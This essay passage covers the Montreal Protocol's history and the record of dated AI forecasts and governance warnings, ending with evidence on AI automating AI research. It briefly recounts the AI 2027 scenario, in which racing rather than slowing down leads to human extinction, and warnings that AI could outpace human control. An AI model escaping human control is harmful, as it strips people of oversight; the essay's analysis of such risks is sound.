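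Many Americans stopped buying spray cans that contained CFCs, and in 1978 the United States banned the gases from most spray cans. Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. These early efforts did more than Works in Progress' *How we fixed the ozone layer* suggests when it calls them far from enough. Production of the two main CFCs had been growing by about 10% a year before 1974, but in 1986 it was no higher than in 1974. If the 10% growth had continued for those twelve years, the air would have held about 50% more of these gases by 1986 than it did, assuming a lifetime of 100 years.

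Progress then stalled for several years. According to Works in Progress, DuPont and other producers resisted regulation, and Anne Gorsuch, Ronald Reagan's first head of the Environmental Protection Agency, dismissed ozone depletion as just another environmental scare. The problem also seemed less alarming as the US National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of the eventual ozone loss from about 16% in 1979 to 5 to 9% in 1982 and 2 to 4% in 1984.

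In March 1985 about twenty governments signed the Vienna Convention, promising to cooperate on research and consider controls later, but they agreed to no cuts. That May, Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that spring ozone over their station had fallen by about 40% since the 1960s. *Power of Publication*, the journal's own history of the episode, notes that earlier models had predicted only limited damage.

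Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, and it came into force on 1 January 1989. They soon tightened its rules on CFCs.

| Agreement | Rule for industrialised countries |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze at 1986 levels, then cut by 20% from mid-1993 and 50% from mid-1998 |
| London, 1990 | End production by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | End production by 1996 |

Developing countries had ten more years to meet the original targets, and later agreed to phase out CFCs by 2010. The 50% cut agreed in 1987 could not have solved the problem, because CFCs would have kept building up in the atmosphere. The treaty succeeded because governments strengthened it after signing.

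### What people knew when they signed

Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later told the Senate that his job had been to negotiate controls on chemicals "suspected of depleting" the ozone layer (Benedick 2005, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*). The word "suspected" was accurate. In September 1987 the theory that CFCs deplete ozone was 13 years old and laboratory work supported it, but nobody had shown that CFCs had caused the Antarctic hole. Some scientists blamed changes in the winds and others the solar cycle.

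A technical paper for the talks, kept in the records of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), warned delegates about "the limited ability of all models" to simulate a complex atmosphere and said that the assumptions about compliance might also be wrong. In his 1991 history of the talks, *Ozone Diplomacy*, Benedick argued that the ozone hole had little influence on the negotiators because its cause was unknown. It certainly affected the public, though. Two weeks after the signing, a research aircraft expedition reported that ozone was disappearing exactly where reactive chlorine was abundant.

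People who had the same evidence disagreed about whether to wait for more. In 1986 Rowland asked what use a science that could make predictions was if everyone just waited for them to come true. Donald Hodel, Reagan's interior secretary, reportedly suggested hats and sunglasses as an alternative to cutting CFCs. The American negotiators wanted a 95% cut, while the European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, and the treaty's 50% cut was a compromise.

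DuPont was still asking for better evidence six months after the signing. Three senators reminded the company of its 1975 promise, and in early March 1988 its chairman replied that the science did not show a need for dramatic cuts. Later that month an international panel led by NASA reported that ozone had also fallen over the northern middle latitudes, where most people live, and within days DuPont announced it would stop making CFCs. A government that had waited for the evidence DuPont wanted would have lost only about half a year, because that evidence happened to arrive quickly.

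### The world without a treaty

To estimate how much damage the treaty prevented, Newman, Oman and colleagues (*What would have happened to the ozone layer*, 2009) simulated a world in which nobody regulated the gases and production grew by 3% a year. In their model, chemistry, radiation and winds affected one another, so ozone loss could cool the stratosphere and change its circulation, which in turn affected the ozone.

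By 2020 the simulated world had lost 17% of its ozone compared with 1980, and by 2065 it had lost 67%. The polar holes lasted all year. Ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere held steady until about 2053, then collapsed to almost nothing within five years because the air there had become cold enough for the reactions that cause the Antarctic hole. By 2060 the summer radiation that burns skin had more than doubled in the northern middle latitudes, and people in Washington could burn in five minutes. Richard Stolarski, one of the researchers, told Live Science that the quantities "may not be absolutely correct" and that the tropical collapse had surprised him.

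Young, Harper and colleagues (2021), in *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink*, added the damage that ultraviolet radiation does to plants. Without the treaty, plants would have grown less, and plants and soils would have taken up less carbon. This would have left an extra 115 to 235 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air by the end of the century and warmed the world by a further 0.5 to 1.0°C. Lancaster University's *Scientists reveal how landmark CFC ban gave planet fighting chance* puts the total extra warming at 2.5°C. Most of the rest would have come from the CFCs themselves, which are powerful greenhouse gases.

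These simulations compare the treaty with no action for most of a century, but governments would surely have acted at some point as ozone disappeared and sunburn became common. A fairer comparison is with a later treaty. If production had grown by 3% a year for ten more years before governments began the same programme, then by the stock arithmetic the return to any given level would come 25 to 40 years later. That would move recovery from the second half of this century to its end or beyond. The delay would do great harm, mostly through skin cancers and lost crops, but much less than losing two-thirds of the ozone layer.

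Estimates suggest that an even faster start would have brought only modest gains. NOAA's *Future Cl-Br Loading and Ozone Depletion*, part of an international assessment in 1991, found that speeding up the phase-outs then under discussion would make chlorine fall below set levels at most ten years sooner. By then every schedule ended in a phase-out, so the options differed by only a few years of emissions, and the exact timetable mattered less than the decision to stop.

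The benefits were visible by the 2010s. In 2015 Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues calculated that without the treaty the Antarctic hole would have been 40% larger by 2013, and that a deep hole would have opened over the Arctic in the unusually cold winter of 2010 to 2011.

### When the ozone layer will recover

The World Meteorological Organization expects ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if current policies continue. Its *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* repeats these dates from the international scientific assessment of 2022. The date for the rest of the world is early partly because carbon dioxide cools the upper stratosphere, which slows the reactions that destroy ozone there.

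Scientists have pushed back the date when they expect chlorine and bromine to fall to their 1980 level at middle latitudes. According to the University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery*, the projected date moved from 2049 in the 2006 assessment to 2066 in the 2022 assessment. Part of the 17-year change came from better estimates of how long the gases last, and the rest came from higher emissions than scientists had expected, including leaks from old equipment and some undocumented production.

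The latest revision comes from an exemption in the treaty. Factories may still use the banned gases as raw materials, or "feedstocks", for other chemicals. Governments allowed this because experts in the 1990s thought that only about 0.5% of production would leak and that feedstock use would shrink. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) report in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* that about 3.6% leaks and that feedstock use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024. If leaks continue at that rate, chlorine and bromine will return to their 1980 level in about 2073 (range 2072 to 2077) instead of 2066. Cutting leaks to 0.5% would avoid the seven-year delay.

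Projected recovery was 43 years away in the 2006 assessment and is 47 years away now, but measurements show improvement over those two decades. WMO reports that ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and have since fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole. The full report of the next assessment, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due at the end of this year.

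The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to recovery. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years, and NOAA (2026), the US oceanic and atmospheric agency, attributed its size to an unusually strong polar vortex. It peaked on 18 September at 27.1 million square kilometres, about 90% of the record set in 2000. Paul Newman, who led the 2009 simulation, estimated that the 2026 hole would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger with the chlorine and bromine levels of 2000.

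### Scoring the warning

The ozone warning does well on two of the four parts of a closing-window claim. People could act usefully by no longer making the gases, and doing so changed the outcome. The evidence that action changed the outcome is much better than for any nuclear treaty. We can't observe a world without the ozone treaty, but chlorine fell after production stopped, as expected from the theory.

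An unplanned test also supports this. After 2012, annual emissions of CFC-11 rose by about 13,000 tonnes, although production should have ended, and scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. Dhomse, Feng and colleagues calculated in 2019 that ten years of such production would delay the end of the Antarctic ozone hole by a few years, and that large continuing emissions could delay it by well over a decade. Emissions fell back within a year or two of the discovery.

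The other two parts fit badly. Molina and Rowland did not say that the chance to act would end by a certain time, and it did not. Agreement became easier to reach after 1985, as evidence accumulated and companies developed substitutes. But nobody has a practical way to remove the gas already in the air. So the ozone case supports the claim that delay can do great harm, but it is not an example of governments meeting a deadline just in time.

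The record of the forecasts is also a reason to be cautious about waiting. Estimates of eventual ozone loss fell over five years from 16% to between 2 and 4%, and a government that took the 1984 figure as final would have seen little reason to act. A year later, researchers reported a 40% loss over Antarctica. The early models had missed the reactions on cloud particles, and their error bars did not reflect that omission. A missing mechanism could equally have made the danger smaller. But because CFCs stay in the air for so long, underestimating the danger would have taken much longer to correct than overestimating it.

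### Why it worked

A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and the company expected to sell the replacements, which cost more. A treaty that bound its competitors was also better for DuPont than American rules alone. For many spray cans, the substitutes were ordinary hydrocarbons that cost less than CFCs.

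Trade rules discouraged countries from staying out of the treaty and letting others bear the cost. Members could not trade CFCs with countries outside the treaty, and later could not import products from them that contained the gases, such as refrigerators. Each new member made staying out more expensive, and every country eventually joined. A fund created in 1990 pays developing countries to switch to substitutes. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, reported that governments meeting in Kigali in November 2026 agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million unspent from earlier years.

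The treaty also made revision routine. Article 6, quoted in a UNEP working paper, requires members to review the controls in 1990 and at least every four years after that, using the latest scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. A large majority can then speed up the cuts on gases already on the list, and the decision binds even the countries that voted against it. This was a good answer to the Collingridge dilemma, because governments could begin with a cut that was too small while they were still unsure, without negotiating and ratifying a new treaty each time they learned more.

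Revising the treaty has limits and can create new work. The first substitutes, hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), also destroy some ozone. The next, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), do not, but they are strong greenhouse gases, so governments agreed in 2016 to cut them too. At the Kigali meeting, members failed to agree on extra monitoring stations or on measures against illegal trade. Even so, the Ozone Secretariat says the treaty has phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

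### Is it a model for harder problems?

Stolarski told NASA Earth Observatory that the treaty had worked better than he expected and that people negotiating over global warming should study it. Young and colleagues, quoted in Mongabay's *In saving the ozone layer we avoided even more intense global warming* (2021), suggested that ozone could show what happens when the world delays or weakens its response to other global problems.

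According to Discover's *Why the Ozone Hole Prompted Global Action—and Why Climate Change Hasn't*, the British scientists who found the ozone hole contrasted the quick response to it with the stalled climate talks. Rowland told Ochert (1999), in *A warm weather warning*, that he feared governments would again need an environmental crisis before they acted.

In 2007 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared what the ozone treaty and the Kyoto Protocol on climate would cost the United States with what the country would gain. By the American government's estimates, the Montreal Protocol would bring the country benefits of about $3.6 trillion for a cost of $21 billion, and cutting CFCs would have been worth about $1.4 trillion to it even if no other country had joined. For Kyoto, the estimates Sunstein used gave the United States costs of $325 billion and benefits of only $12 billion. Such figures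 depend heavily on how economists value future lives and damage, but a gap this large means that no one had to persuade the United States, the ozone treaty's most powerful member, to make a sacrifice.

Cheating was also easy to detect. CFCs spread through the whole atmosphere, so a few stations far from any factory can pick up illegal emissions. Nothing similar existed for uranium plants in 1946, which is why the Americans wanted inspectors on Soviet soil. CFCs also offered no military advantage, so a country that gave them up did not have to fear a neighbour that secretly kept some.

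The case is therefore a good model for problems with few producers, affordable substitutes and violations that outsiders can see. Where these are missing, its most useful lesson may be to start with an inadequate rule and a fixed date to review it. That takes time. The British scientists published their discovery of the hole 11 years after the first warning, and governments agreed on a full phase-out five years after that. If a danger went from theory to irreversible harm in two or three years, there would be no time to strengthen the first rule.

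## Dated claims about AI and what came of them

Some forecasters think AI could leave governments only two or three years to act. People have been making dated predictions about AI for almost seventy years, at first about what machines would be able to do and more recently about how long governments have to control them.

### Simon, Good and Vinge

In 1958 Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, and the computer scientist Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Simon wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". A computer first beat the world chess champion in a match in 1997, 29 years after the predicted date. In 1985 machines could not do all the work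 a person could, and none could hold a conversation.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good judged it "more probable than not" that within the twentieth century someone would build a machine far cleverer than any human. He argued that such a machine could design still better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The paper opened with a claim that few people would now make in the same form: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." According to the writer James Barrat, Good suspected by 1998 that "survival" should be replaced with "extinction".

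In March 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge told a NASA symposium, "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence." He said the human era would end soon afterwards, and that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

Simon was wrong about the date. Good's miss counts less against him because he put the chance at only a little over a half. A critic who had given his prediction a 5% chance would have put the chance of a miss at 95%, about twice Good's own figure. Vinge's thirty years ended in March 2023 without a machine that surpassed people in general ability, but his outer limit of 2030 has not yet passed.

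None of the three made the full claim that a window for action was closing. Good urged people to build the machine early but did not say when it would be too late. Vinge doubted that anyone could prevent superhuman intelligence, because competition would drive people to build it. He thought people could at best influence how it began.

### Studies of AI forecasts

Forecasts collected without regard to how they turned out are a fairer test than famous failures. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To*, used a database of 257 predictions, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those put it 15 to 25 years from when the forecaster was writing. Forecasters of the Soviet bomb similarly kept saying it was five years away.

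Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked no different from anyone else's. Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, found in 2015 that this result came from a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. So their data don't show that expertise is useless for predicting AI, although people still cite the paper as evidence that it is.

Surveys and forecasting tournaments give better evidence, because their organisers fix the questions in advance and keep every answer. Participants have often underestimated how quickly AI would progress.

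| Forecasters | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 352 AI researchers, 2016 | AI able to write a good high-school essay by 2026 | 2022, four years early |
| The same researchers | Robots able to fold laundry as well as shop staff by about 2022 | Missed |
| Forecasters hired by Jacob Steinhardt, 2021 | 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, by June 2022, and about 50% by 2025 | 50.3% by June 2022 |
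| Superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records), 2022 | Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 | 2025 |
| AI experts in the same tournament | The same score in 2030 | 2025 |

Paul Christiano, who now thinks a dangerous superintelligence could be a year away, also underestimated AI's chances at the olympiad. In early 2022 he put the chance of an AI winning gold by 2025 below 8%, while Eliezer Yudkowsky put it above 16%. One surprise proves little about either man, but it shows that people who give alarming forecasts do not always overestimate AI progress.

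Researchers tended to underestimate progress on written tests and overestimate progress on physical work, so the olympiad does not show that every forecast about AI is too slow.

Forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is worded. When Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When the question was when machines could fully automate every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they are 69 years apart. A single date quoted from such a survey therefore depends on which question is chosen. The estimate for tasks was also 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before.

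### AI 2027

The best-known recent forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In the story, a leading American company has AI that codes better than its best engineers by March 2027, and AI that surpasses people at everything by the end of that year. In October 2027 the company's overseers must choose between slowing down to make the system safe and racing China, which leads to human extinction.

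The scenario therefore contains a closing window with all four parts, including a date. But it was presented as one plausible course of events, and Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2028, meaning he thought AGI as likely as not to arrive by then.

In late 2025 Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for AGI later, to around 2030, and some newspapers reported this as a retreat. He then moved his forecasts earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) defines an "automated coder" as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Between January and April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for that point moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that of his co-author Eli Lifland moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

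They gave specific reasons. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that AI can complete about half the time. Kokotajlo had thought the length of these tasks was doubling every five and a half months, but new models led him to change his estimate to four months. He also judged, without a measurement to settle it, that an automated coder would need to reliably handle tasks that take a person about one year, rather than three.

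Unlike forecasts that stayed twenty years away, his moved to an earlier date. In January his median forecast put the automated coder nearly four years away, and in April it put it a little over two years away. Still, a median that moves by about eighteen months in three months is a poor basis for a hard deadline.

The near-term predictions in the AI 2027 scenario have held up fairly well, but events have run late. For mid-2025 it described agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) as impressive but unreliable, and most users then would have agreed. It also expected them to score 85% on a standard test of fixing real software bugs, when the best actual score that summer was about 75%. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the project, estimated that events were going about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, the superhuman coder predicted for March 2027 would arrive around March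 2028. The choice about whether to slow down, set in October 2027, would come in early 2029, a delay of only about sixteen months because the scenario covers such a short period.

Opinion about AI has swung more than the technology. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded in July 2026, Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, recalled making an episode on why experts' timelines had lengthened, just as they were shortening again. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought they were a decade from working. Two months later he said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Wiblin could find no breakthrough to explain the change. As far as he could tell, companies had used more data and computing power until the models made few enough mistakes to finish long tasks. He also noted that since 2022 people had repeatedly predicted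 that progress was about to stall, and it never had.

### What AI can do now

Earlier predictions about AI that failed are a poor guide to what it can do in late 2026. The best systems often finish software tasks that would take a professional a day or more, and Anthropic reports that its model Claude writes 80% of the company's code. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of forty experts that the UN General Assembly set up, tracked scores on several hard tests. The best score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026, and the best score on a test of doctoral-level science questions rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95%.

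Newell and Simon's 1958 prediction that a computer would prove an important new theorem has also come true. In 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in geometry, and AI has since settled other problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades. Even on a strict reading, the prediction came true about sixty years late.

Simon's 1965 forecast remains unmet, because machines still cannot do every kind of work a person can. Wiblin pointed to AI managers that struggled to run a real shop and café, and he warned against reading too much into METR's measure. METR's rule of thumb is that when a model completes half of a set of tasks, it always succeeds at a third of them, sometimes succeeds at another third and never succeeds at the rest. A company cannot replace its staff with a model that never succeeds at a third of their work. These failures limit how widely people can use AI,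 but they are weaker grounds for doubting warnings about dangerous abilities in particular fields, such as hacking.

### Warnings about the time left to govern AI

In June 2023, Matt Clifford, an adviser to the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said in a television interview that within two years AI could help create weapons able to kill many people. He wanted a framework for controlling large models in place by then. He also said that two years was at the early end of experts' estimates, but *The Times* ran the story as "Two years to save the world".

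Clifford was partly right about the danger. In May 2025 Anthropic released a model with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic training make biological weapons. But June 2025 passed without an attack on that scale or a binding global framework, and governments could still create such a framework. The newspaper's hard deadline proved wrong, but Clifford himself had forecast a risk, which one uneventful period can't refute.

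In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They urged governments to agree to ban certain AI behaviors and uses, with robust enforcement, "by the end of 2026", and to act "before the window for meaningful intervention closes". Fewer than four weeks remain, and governments have no such agreement. The European Union's AI Act bans some uses, but *The UN says AI is moving faster than the rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as one of the few binding frameworks in force anywhere.

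The signatories asked governments to reach agreement by the end of 2026, but did not say that the window would close then. If no agreement exists by that date, it will show only that governments did not do what the signatories asked, and it would be unfair to say that the signatories had been wrong about the window.

Within two days, news coverage turned a cautious statement in the UN panel's July 2026 report into a warning that time was running out. The panel's members wrote that the world's AI rules were fragmented, but that "the window to establish shared evidence standards and coordinate global oversight remains open". Dickinson (2026), in *AI explained*, an article for the UN's own news service, paraphrased this as a window that is open "but may not stay that way for long". The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026) repeated the paraphrase in its text, under a headline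 that the window "is closing". Euronews' *Window to control AI is closing and it could widen inequality* (2026) made the same claim in its title. Much the same happened with the climate scientists' milestone for 2030.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gave a reason for hurry, a version of the Collingridge dilemma that it called the evidence dilemma. It considered the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and planned to update its findings regularly. Its next annual report will feed into a second round of UN talks in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page.

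UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in *Secretary-General's Statement at the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023) that the gap between AI and its governance was "wide and growing". At the launch of the panel's report he told governments, "Do not wait." Neither warning included a deadline. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, he urged countries to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). His term ends on 31 December, so he will leave office before that deadline.

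An earlier deadline set by Guterres is a better test. In July 2023 he called for a binding treaty by 2026 to ban weapons that select and attack targets without human control. The day after the Barbados speech, he was still asking the Security Council to launch negotiations, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He told the council that today's wars had become proving grounds for AI-enabled targeting, and armies that rely on a weapon are harder to persuade to give it up. The delay may therefore have made a treaty harder to reach, though governments could still negotiate one in 2027.

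On 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham warned a committee of MPs of a "tipping point", without dating it. Byrne (2026) published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Burnham had just received a letter from the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, which said that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. The institute called it "highly uncertain" how far this would go, including whether AI could build better AI with no human involvement. It also said that current safety methods had "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham wants a deal in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies.

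The table shows what each date was for.

| Warning | Date given | What the date marks | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clifford, June 2023 | June 2025 | When AI could become very dangerous | Some dangerous abilities, no mass attack |
| Guterres, July 2023 | 2026 | Target for a treaty on autonomous weapons | Negotiations not begun |
| Red lines, September 2025 | End of 2026 | Target for an agreement | No agreement |
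| UN panel, July 2026 | None | – | Untestable on timing |
| Guterres, November 2026 | November 2027 | Target for a framework | Still open |
| Burnham, November 2026 | None | – | Untestable on timing |

On the four-part test, all six warnings rest on the assumption that governments can do something useful now. That is plausible, since no technical barrier stops them from agreeing on testing rules. None of the six includes a date when the opportunity to act will end. We don't know whether that opportunity would be hard to reopen or whether an agreement would change the outcome. A missed target is evidence of how governments act, but it doesn't show how much time they have.

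### How much the misses should count

Early misses do not refute later claims. If a technology takes a century to arrive, every forecast that it will arrive sooner fails, even if the forecaster was right that it was coming. The errors of recent forecasts like Kokotajlo's are a better guide to the next one, because he extrapolates from a measured trend, while Simon extrapolated from a few programs that solved puzzles. Progress has so far been about a third slower than *AI 2027* projected, and the forecasts in the table of surveys and tournaments missed by years, some too early and others too late.

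When a deadline passes with no apparent loss, that is evidence against the next claim of a hard deadline, and the evidence is stronger the more visible the loss would have been. If missing a real deadline would produce a visible loss 90% of the time, and the date passes with no apparent loss, the odds that the deadline was real fall by a factor of ten. A lost chance to govern AI might be much harder to see, because companies could become too powerful to regulate, or systems too widespread to recall, without any obvious event. If the loss would be visible only 30% of the time, the odds fall by a factor of only about 1.4 (1/0.7).

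On the harshest reading, Clifford's date, the weapons treaty and the red lines were all hard deadlines. If nobody can see a loss from any of them by early 2027, the three factors of about 1.4 multiply to about 2.9, and someone who had been 20% confident in warnings of this kind should be about 8% confident in the next one. The actual discount should be smaller, because the weapons treaty may well have involved a loss and the warnings are not independent. For example, Maria Ressa, the journalist who announced the red lines call at the UN, co-chairs the UN panel with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who signed the call.

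The same calculation does not test claims that delay makes action harder. That would take a measure of difficulty, such as how many companies can build the most advanced models or how many governments would have to sign an agreement. Someone who believes in a hard deadline can make the claim testable by naming the event that would end the chance to act, as Christiano did with the theft of a system. Others could then check whether the event had happened instead of arguing about whether a date had passed.

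## The argument that AI makes the next few years special

A forecaster can miss a date and still be right that something unusual is coming. The main argument for thinking so about AI does not need an exact date. It has four steps:

1. Spending on AI is rising from a tiny share of the world economy to a large one. This can happen only once, so an unusual amount of progress falls in these years.
2. AI may soon do most of the work of AI research.
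3. Better AI would then build still better AI, which could cause an intelligence explosion.
4. Some choices that people make during the explosion could last for a very long time.

MacAskill, who once thought the hinge of history claim almost certainly false, now accepts much of this argument.

### Why MacAskill changed his mind

In early 2025 MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he took seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years, with an intelligence explosion soon after. He described two ways of forecasting. One is to start from base rates, as he did when he gave the hinge of history claim a low prior, which suggest that technology will keep advancing as steadily as it has for a century. The other is to start from how the thing being forecast works. In early 2020, for example, coronavirus cases were growing exponentially, and anyone who extrapolated that growth could see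 that it would upend daily life, however stable daily life had been until then. MacAskill thinks the second method also did better on the arrival of vaccines, solar power and AI progress, and that some people who used it made money from their bets.

He admitted that he had kept score only informally, and that superforecasters do not share many of his present views. The tally is weak evidence because he chose the cases himself, and in most of them an exponential trend continued for longer than people expected. Ehrlich reasoned from the exponential growth of population, and Groves from the practical difficulty of making a bomb, and both were badly wrong. The solar example supports both sides, because Naam, who was among the first to foresee the solar boom, is sceptical in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026) that AI will rapidly improve itself.

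Superforecasters' disagreement is weaker evidence on this subject than on others, because they expected AI to win gold at the mathematical olympiad ten years later than it did. MacAskill's other reason for changing his mind is stronger. By 2025, unlike when he first formed his view, models were doing fairly well on tests of machine-learning research, which he considers the crucial ability, and researchers had documented how fast computing power and algorithmic efficiency were growing.

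### Spending that can rise only once

MacAskill called AI's move from a tiny fraction of the economy to quite a large one "a one-time change". The largest American technology companies spent roughly $400 billion, or about 0.35% of world output, on capital projects in 2025, mostly for data centres. If that sum doubled every year while the world economy grew by 3.5%, it would reach about 2.5% of output after three years, 9% after five and two-thirds after eight. Data centres will not take up two-thirds of the world's income, so annual doubling has to end within a decade.

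This matters because much of AI's progress has come from using more computing power. Suppose AGI needs between ten times and ten billion times as much as today's largest models, and each of the ten tenfold steps up to that maximum is equally likely to be the last one needed. Suppose also that computing power grows tenfold every eighteen months during the surge, and tenfold every eight years once spending can grow only as fast as the economy. Five years of surge would then cover about 3.3 steps, giving a 33% chance of reaching AGI in that time. The five years after the surge would cover about 0.6 steps, giving a 6% chance.

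The 33% depends on the guess that there are ten steps, and with thirty it would be 11%. But either way, the surge years are about five times as likely to bring AGI as the five years that follow, so this part of the argument holds up well.

It also implies that progress may slow sharply if the surge ends without AGI. In an interview recorded in July 2026, Ord pointed out that some of the early growth came from redirecting existing chip factories to AI, which companies cannot do twice, and that new factories take years to build. The supply of human writing is also limited, and each year's new books and papers add little to what models have already learned from.

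A one-time surge in spending does not by itself make a period decisive for the long-run future. British spending on railways rose from almost nothing to about 7% of national income in 1847 and then fell. Railways changed the country permanently, but nobody gained lasting control over its values. The case that AI is different depends on the remaining steps of the argument.

### AI that does AI research

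OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, have published figures on how much of their research AI now does. The table combines OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) with an assessment by Anthropic. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes both.

| Measure | Early 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: delegated tasks of two to four human hours that agents finished unaided | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
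| OpenAI: the same for tasks of four to eight hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Anthropic: share of AI research and development work that Claude led | Under 1% (February) | 26% (August) |

OpenAI's researchers changed which tasks they delegated during those months, so part of the rise may have come from people learning what to hand over. Anthropic's figure covers tasks that Claude mostly completed from a broad instruction under supervision, and it is based partly on Claude's own ratings.

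AI agents' abilities are also uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring a training run but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' judgement. They credited people with the ideas behind one recent model, GPT-6 Astra, but said an AI tool had helped produce key insights for its successor.

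If people spent no time on Claude's 26% of the work, research would take 74% as long as before, or go about 1.35 times as fast. For it to go ten times as fast, AI would have to do 90% of the work. The tasks that only people can do therefore limit the pace, however well AI does the others.

METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and that AI assistance probably explained most of this. The estimate did not come from a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. In July, METR (2026) had cited researchers' own estimates of their speed-up, which ranged from about twofold to fourfold, and noted that the reports behind them included strong cautions. There is now fairly good evidence that AI is speeding up AI research,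 but much less that it can do the research without people.

### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of a very large body of text, and its loss measures how badly it does this. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November, gives the loss of OpenAI's models on a sample of the company's own code. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants AI companies to use this measure to set shared safety standards.

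In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model assigned to the correct next piece of text was rising by about 2% a year and is now rising by about 17% a year.

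This could be the start of a feedback loop, but there is a simpler explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. In the blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, TheZvi (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, though they were released almost three years apart. Over the whole period since 2022, loss fell by an average of between 0.04 and 0.05 a year, about twice the slow rate and less than a third of the fast one.

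Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. TheZvi doubts this, but notes that OpenAI says it tested the models on a small amount of text. Loss also leaves out the later stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems by trial and error. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's curve and listed this omission as one reason to be cautious about using loss to set limits.

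Other measures do not show the same jump. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) ("METR proposes an explanation for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and the capability measures") reports that two indices of overall ability have continued on their earlier trends. METR tentatively explains the gap by differences in how well models use longer answers.

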